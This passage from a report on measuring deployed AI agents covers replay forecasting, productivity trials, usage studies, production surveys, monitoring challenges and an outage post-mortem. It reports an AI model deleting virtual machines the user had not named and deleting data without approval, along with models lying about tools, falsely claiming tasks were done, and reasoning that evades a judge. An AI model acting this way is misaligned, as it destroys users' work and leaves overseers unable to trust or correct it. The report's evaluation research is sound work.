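Replay also suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. However, some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

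One incident that OpenAI's monitor found resembles the wrong refund. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others and ran destructive clean-up on them without asking. It later reported that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

By September 2026, OpenAI had run the simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The judge relied on written reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it did the same for Astra, some of the drop could be misbehaviour it missed.

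### What old conversations leave out

Replay often misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The shop's repeated refunds, which happen once in 100,000 runs, have the same chance of appearing in a replay of one day's traffic. Replaying a month of traffic would raise that to about 95%, but would require 300,000 runs of the new model.

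Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the failure rate for the oversampling. The shop could do this with customers who have two similar orders, using the same weights as when it samples traces. This helps only if somebody can guess where the failures are, and it can't reveal a failure caused by a tool that the old agent never had.

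The old agent also shaped the recorded conversations. If the current refund agent always begins by asking for an order number, most replayed conversations will contain one, and the shop will learn little about how a new agent handles customers who leave it out. Customers also adapt to what an agent can do. Once they discover that the new agent can arrange exchanges, they will ask for them, and the old traffic contains no such requests.

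Replaying a single reply also can't show how the new model's early mistakes would affect later turns. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the team's forecasts. But those forecasts were about how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary chats, and a later section describes a long-running model whose failures earlier tests had missed.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use. The chat study included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details beforehand. The study left out temporary chats, the business version of ChatGPT, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' software. The shop's refund agent would be in that last group, so the published rates may not apply to it. The shop could replay its own traces instead, if it still has the recorded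 messages and tool results.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't obtain a developer's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with private production data. Estimates from the public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. Predictions based on the public replay about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

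*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes this test in more detail and extends it to more models. When given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the behaviour appeared more than a year after the data was collected. Outsiders also lack access to the models' full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error factor for dishonesty and similar behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0, and worsened forecasts of concealed uncertainty the most.

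Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

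Public chats are a much weaker guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. To replay agents, outsiders would need recent public runs that include the tool results, and a developer willing to check their forecasts against its private traffic.

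## Comparing agents with work done without them

Replay can show that a new agent misbehaves less than the old one, but the shop might still do better with no agent. To find out, it has to compare the agent with people doing the same work without it. Most detailed evidence of this kind comes from software development, where companies adopted agents early and record almost every change to the code.

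### A coin flip for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the evaluation organisation METR ran from February to June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

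Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team then estimated the change in average completion time:

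$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI not allowed}]} - 1$$

The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Here is what the forecasts and the result would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
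| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had done the work themselves. In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, which may explain where the time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

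The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change which tasks the trial compared. This matters because when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's forecast length. A study that measured output by lines of code would have found a large benefit in the same work.

The coin flips assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI side, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw difference in time was 34%, and the team's correction for difficulty reduced it to 19%.

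Developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join the trial, since they would have had to do about half of their tasks without AI. The result may not apply to new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code. Completion time included the changes a developer made after code review but not the reviewer's time, and the trial did not measure how much maintenance the code needed later.

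Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers completed a small, standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

### When developers won't work without AI

The 2025 result is out of date because the models in the trial are now several generations old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

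METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

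Withholding a few tasks from an experiment can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and two take two hours each with AI but 20 hours each without it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, though it also says that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20% speed-up using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, and does not present this figure as a best guess.

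Other problems are harder to correct. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI. METR is considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would stop developers from withholding individual tasks but could make more of them refuse to take part.

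Surveys are easier to run and give much higher estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but which the project didn't much need.

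There are good reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. It was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

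### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Companies can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by using records of all the work their developers did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

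Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. If the whole company had started splitting its work into smaller pull requests, for example, the subtraction would remove the resulting increase. Their main estimate is 1.46 times the baseline.

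The baseline accounts for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month, but the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. If a developer started using AI in the same month they took on a busy new project, AI would look more effective than it was. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

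The extra pull requests appear to be substantive. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than other kinds of work. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same, but He et al. estimate that reversals per developer rose by about 40% because there were more pull requests.

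Much of the strain fell on code review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Human reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from 19%.

He and colleagues followed developers for more than two years, much longer than either METR experiment. They measured the load on reviewers, but not defects, outages or how hard the code was to maintain. Such harm might not show up in the merge and reversal rates, since a reviewer with twice the work may approve code they would once have questioned. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the researchers suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

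### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might be using AI in ways that the data don't show.

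These are the estimated cumulative effects of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

| Outcome | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work needs the output of the stage before it as well as human effort, for example to review code or prepare a release. Extra code is of limited use if people have no more time for the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that code can replace human effort only to a small degree. If the two have equal weight, a simplification for this example, the output of a stage is

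$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the human effort, both relative to their old levels. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The team also examined four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps grew overall, but their total use in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't be used to tell which.

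The earlier baseline removes seasonal effects such as holidays, but not other changes from one year to the next. Adoption was also not random, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this by matching on activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI as a check. They could judge quality only indirectly, from figures such as ratings and downloads. The marketplaces they studied also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which is a serious gap because such software can save a company money.

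### Why the answers differ so much

All of these measures can be accurate for the same person. For example, a hypothetical developer used to finish ten tasks in 20 hours. With an agent, she finishes the same ten in 18 hours and spends the remaining two hours on five small jobs she would previously have skipped, but she still publishes one release.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Time spent on the original tasks | 10% less |
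| Pull requests, at one per task | 50% more |
| Releases | No change |

METR measured the time that people spent on tasks they had already chosen, so its trial could not measure the value of extra jobs. The study by He and colleagues counted the extra jobs but could not determine their value. Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring what users receive by counting releases, though a release can contain one correction or a year's work.

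The effect of AI also depends on the kind of work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. METR's first trial used large, mature projects, where AI may have helped less.

Reviews of the wider literature also find that results depend on how they are measured. *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds that effects shrink as studies measure more of the work, and that the largest reported gains come from vendors and self-reports. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) notes that some surveys word their questions so positively that developers slowed down by AI can only disagree, which counts as a neutral answer.

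### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Counts of finished tasks also depend on who decides that a task is finished. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench tasks, uses automated tests. In real projects, the maintainers who look after the code decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 changes by people, which the projects had all accepted years before.

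The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. The average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the automated tests.

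Tests check the behaviours that somebody thought to write down. A maintainer also asks whether the change solves the whole problem, whether it breaks something elsewhere and whether the next person will understand it. Some of the rejections were for poor style, but others were for code that failed to fix the reported problem. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write a test for one specific solution, so a different valid solution may fail. METR looked for this and found it in only one of 27 tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

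The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, but the true figure could be between about 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR warns against treating the study as a contest between agents and people. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human changes had already been through review. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR did not track the code after it was accepted or compare the total time people would need to make each change acceptable.

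### A fair comparison for the refund agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large customer service experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, covering 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that answered standard requests, and to take over when it ran into trouble. The other workers answered every chat themselves.

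With the agent, chats were shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within seven days. But customers gave much lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent could handle. Workers often rescued a chat when the agent could not solve the problem, but they were less successful when the system alerted them only after the customer had become frustrated. The agent also helped with the chats it could not handle, because workers paid more attention to them.

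The system is now two years old, its trial lasted 17 days and customers rated only 17% of chats. Still, the design is a good model for the shop. Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the experiment could detect the agent's effect on chats it took no part in.

Before anyone reads the requests, the shop could randomly assign 5% of new customers to a separate group of employees and the rest to the agent. If the agent hands a case to an employee, that case should still count as the agent's. Otherwise the agent would look better whenever it passed on a hard request, much as METR's estimates left out the tasks that developers withheld. Graders should see the request, the orders and the refund, but not who issued it. By the formula used earlier, the shop would need to grade about 1,140 cases from each group to tell a 2% failure rate from 4%. At 500 cases a day, the employees would reach that number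 in three days.

The shop also needs to count all the time its staff spend, including checking and repairs. Suppose an employee takes six minutes to answer a request and 20 minutes to repair a failure. The agent hands 10% of cases to staff, who spend eight minutes on each, and checking a run takes three minutes. Staff could check 5% of runs afterwards, or they could check every run before the refund goes out and catch three-quarters of the failures.

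| Staff minutes per case | No agent | Agent, 5% checked | Agent, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Checking runs | 0 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Repairing failures | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.4 | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| Cases that fail | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Checking every run takes nearly half the time saved, but it leaves fewer failures than when staff work alone, provided the checkers stay attentive. He et al. saw human review become less thorough as the volume of work grew, so the shop should add some refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the checkers catch. It should also measure staff time from its records instead of asking people how much time they think they saved.

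The shop should then follow both groups for at least three months, because some wrong refunds come to light late. Even so, the comparison will probably miss the repeated refunds, the agent's rarest and most expensive failure. There is a 75% chance that none would occur in the 28,500 cases the agent handles in three days. The shop would have to estimate the average cost of repeated refunds from other evidence, such as tests designed to provoke the failure, and add it to the agent's costs.

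## What usage data and surveys show about deployed agents

A shop that compares its agent with its own staff learns about one agent. Model suppliers can see thousands of agents, and surveys reach teams that would never publish their traces. These sources contain little evidence about how often agents fail, but they do show how much freedom people give them, and an agent with less freedom can do less harm when it fails.

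### Turns of 45 seconds and 45 minutes

Anthropic's February 2026 study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, and samples of sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent. The API sample covers thousands of customers but shows each call separately. The Claude Code samples show whole sessions, but only for one product, used mostly for programming. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude labelled them.

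The study timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model release, which suggests that better models did not cause the whole increase. Anthropic's proposed explanation is that frequent users came to trust the agent and gave it harder work, while the product also improved. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and newcomers use the agent more cautiously.

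Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures human working time, so it isn't comparable to turn length, which measures how long the agent runs.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both patterns to people moving from approving every step to watching for problems.

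That may be right, but the experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The refund agent should have done this for the customer with two kettles. These figures count only the times Claude stopped, so they don't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

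Among the calls from customers' agents, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a run has hundreds of steps, but such runs also have the most chances to go wrong.

### What a figure of 0.8% can hide

Claude classified 80% of the customers' tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to do something irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

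The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, the ones marking no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some marked human involvement where there was none. The figure may also miss some human review, because some customers may check an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, and such a low share is not necessarily reassuring, because harmless calls reduce it. If an agent makes four look-ups and then one irreversible payment, 20% of its calls are irreversible. If it makes 124 look-ups before the same payment, the share falls to 0.8%, but the payment is just as risky. Coding agents make many harmless calls, such as reading files, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample.

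The share of runs that contain an irreversible action could be much higher than the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-call runs would contain at least one. But most runs would contain none if a few kinds of agent made all the irreversible calls. Anthropic can't tell which is closer to the truth, because it can't reliably group its customers' calls into runs.

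Sampling by call also overrepresents uses that take many calls per run. If a coding agent that makes 100 calls per run and a refund agent that makes three are run equally often, the coding agent accounts for 97% of the calls. Customer service made up a few per cent of the calls in the study, but its share of runs may well be larger.

Claude also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and the study reports the average for each cluster of similar calls. The riskiest examples include back doors for stealing access keys (6.0), moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, not real use. But an average can also hide a dangerous call. If 999 calls in a cluster score 2 and one scores 10, the average is 2.008. The study leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous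 use by a single customer would not appear. Averages like these can miss failures such as the one in the shop's table of costs that was both the rarest and the most expensive.

Whether an action can be undone also doesn't determine whether it does harm. Nobody can unsend a thank-you email, but it is harmless. The shop could in principle recover a wrong refund, but it loses the money because nobody notices the mistake. The labels describe the kind of action, not whether it was correct, so a refund for the cracked kettle and one for the intact kettle would probably get the same scores. The study therefore gives no failure rate for customers' agents.

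A company can see more when it reviews its own agents. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. No alerts at the highest severity level came from real conversations.

### Success depends on who is asking

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions through April, by some 235,000 people. It measures delegation by decisions and actions instead of time. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

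This study estimates success by two criteria. For a judged success, a model reads the transcript and assesses whether the user got what they wanted. A verified success also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

| User's expertise at the task | At least partial success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 77% | 15% |
| Intermediate or higher | 91–92% | 28–33% |

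A company could truthfully say that the same agent succeeds in nine out of ten sessions or in three out of ten, depending on which column it uses. The wide gap between the columns doesn't mean that most sessions failed, because some were partly successful and others may have succeeded without leaving any evidence.

The difference between the rows matters for demonstrations because the presenter usually knows the task well. A buyer whose staff are new to the work should expect worse results than the demonstration shows. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the user's broad occupation. But a model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly for other reasons might make its user look more expert.

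Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study also excludes runs without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The shop's refund agent runs with no employee watching, so the shop can learn little about it from these success rates.

### How production teams check their agents

Usage data shows little of what happens around an agent, such as who checks its work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) questioned people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so the results are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

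The last column below gives the 95% range that a random sample of the same size would support.

| Finding | Count | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| A judge model checks it | 16 of 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| Team compared the agent with a non-agent baseline | 12 of 31 | 39% | 24–56% |
| Team says no meaningful baseline exists | 8 of 31 | 26% | 14–43% |
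| Agent takes about ten steps or fewer before a person steps in | 41 of 60 | 68% | 56–79% |
| Interviewed team has no benchmark | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |

The paper prints no number of respondents for the two baseline results, but both percentages fit a total of 31.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the sample was not random. Pan and colleagues found survey respondents through a conference and a course at Berkeley, a meetup and social networks, and began the interviews with their own professional contacts. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The sample of 86 did not include teams that had abandoned their agents, and people who test carefully may have been more willing to answer questions about testing. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as a description of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

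Only about four in ten teams had compared their agent with the software or people that did the work without it. Teams told the interviewers that the comparison is hard when the old process mixed several programs, written procedures and human judgement. Among respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but teams that preferred their old method would probably have kept it and so had no deployed agent to report.

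The 15 teams without a benchmark still tested their agents by comparing versions, collecting user feedback and monitoring the agents in production. Building a benchmark can take months of collecting and labelling cases, especially in regulated fields with no public data. Feedback can also be slow. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learns of mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

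Every interviewed team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. At two of them, the judge rated its confidence in each output, and the team sent the low-confidence outputs to experts along with a random sample of the rest.

### Short runs and read-only access

Respondents most often ranked reliability as their biggest problem, yet these agents were in use. Pan and colleagues attribute their use to the limits that teams put on the agents.

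One limit is the length of a run. The agent in the earlier example, which gets 99% of steps right and never recovers from an error, fails in 63% of 100-step runs. If a person checks the work after every ten steps, and finds and repairs nine out of ten faulty stretches, only about 9% of runs end with a mistake. The agent still makes errors at the same rate, but most are repaired before they can affect many later steps.

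Teams also limit what an agent may change. One interviewed team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems and writes a report for an engineer. It can read the systems but not modify them. Other teams let an agent make changes only in an isolated copy, where automatic checks run before anything reaches the real system. About half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's employees, who can spot an error and report it to a colleague.

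The shop could similarly let its agent propose refunds for an employee to issue. In the earlier comparison of staff time, such checks caught three-quarters of the failures but took up nearly half the time saved. They would also almost eliminate repeated refunds, the shop's most expensive failure, because an employee would have to approve every refund.

An agent with read-only access may still reveal what it has read. More than two-thirds of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

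A year of safe use would be poor evidence for letting the shop's agent issue refunds by itself, because an employee was checking its proposals. Without that check, mistakes that an employee used to catch in a few seconds would cost the shop money. The managers would learn more from how many proposals employees had rejected, and what each would have cost if nobody had checked it.

The survey offers almost no evidence about agents that choose their own steps. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so many of these systems are closer to what Anthropic's guide calls workflows. Only one team let its agent explore without a set path, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. The interviewed teams also used models that are now more than a year old. Better models may cope with longer runs, but evaluators would have to test them on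 such runs to find out.

### Many teams record runs, fewer grade them

LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, received 1,340 responses to the public survey for its *State of Agent Engineering* report between 18 November and 2 December 2025. About 57% of respondents had agents in production.

| Practice | All respondents | With agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
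| Tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline tests on a fixed set of cases | 52.4% | Not reported |
| Grading of live runs | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

The 89% figure can be misleading because observability can mean just a chart of response times and errors, which would not reveal the wrong refund. The 62% with detailed tracing are closer to having the record a reviewer needs, though even a detailed trace may omit the messages and order numbers. More than half of the respondents with agents in production did not grade live runs, and nearly a quarter did no evaluation at all, so their traces may contain failures that nobody has looked for.

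LangChain has a commercial interest in the gap between recording and grading. Its *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) cites the survey's figures, then presents the company's evaluation product as a way to close the gap. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but people who answer a tracing vendor's survey probably use tracing tools more than most. Nearly two-thirds of respondents worked in technology, and about half in companies with fewer than 100 people. The true share of companies that trace their agents could be a good deal lower than the survey suggests.

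The two surveys roughly agree on how teams evaluate agents. Among the organisations in LangChain's survey that evaluate their agents, 59.8% use human review and 53.3% use judge models, compared with 74% and 52% in the survey by Pan and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both surveys drew on people in the same professional circles and LangChain's tools were the most popular frameworks among Pan's respondents.

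Testing may be spreading. LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, put offline evaluation at 39.8% and online evaluation, which grades live runs, at 32.5%. But a change in who took the survey could explain part of the increase.

### Why grading live runs is hard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so many teams stop at recording. This report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists the difficulties but does not count how many organisations face each one.

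Several of the problems participants raised match the survey results. Participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline before deployment, and how far a system should depart from it before someone acts. They also lacked reliable correct answers to grade against. Answers for live requests often arrive late, are expensive to produce or never exist. A test set comes with its answers, which probably helps explain why more teams test offline than grade live runs.

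Records can also be incomplete. When an agent's work passes through several systems, each may keep its own log, and someone has to combine them. Participants pointed out that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, so the company may have no record of that use. Privacy rules can stop a supplier from sharing its logs, and companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad.

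Asking users is not an easy substitute. Workshop participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. The shop's complaints are similarly skewed toward unhappy customers.

The most practical obstacle is the amount of work. Rao and colleagues report that human reviewers struggle to keep up as a system gains users, and that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. LangChain estimates that a person can assess 50 to 100 traces an hour, which is faster than the three minutes per trace assumed for the shop. Even at that speed, reading all of the shop's traces would take 100 to 200 hours of work a day. LangChain suggests starting by using a judge model to assess 10% of live runs. For the shop, that would be 1,000 runs a day, including an average of one wrong refund.

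## Failures that tests missed and production revealed

Post-mortems, the accounts that companies write after something has gone wrong, often give dates, causes and the checks that had passed. This makes them better for explaining how a particular failure got past the tests than surveys, which can show how many teams test their agents but don't explain individual failures.

### Three faults behind one complaint

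In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults, all in the software and servers that run the model.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
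| Corrupted text | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious mistakes | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a canary release. None of them stopped these faults.

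One reason is that the misrouting began small, with 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 one-request tasks normally has 80 failures, and chance alone can move that total by 17 in either direction. With 0.8% misrouted, eight requests would reach the wrong servers, and if half of those failed, the benchmark would show about four extra failures, too few to distinguish from chance. After a routine load-balancing change, misrouting reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The same benchmark would then have shown more than 70 extra failures, but only if its requests passed through the live routing. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests it had not been doing so.

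The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and this clustering does not show up in an average over all requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

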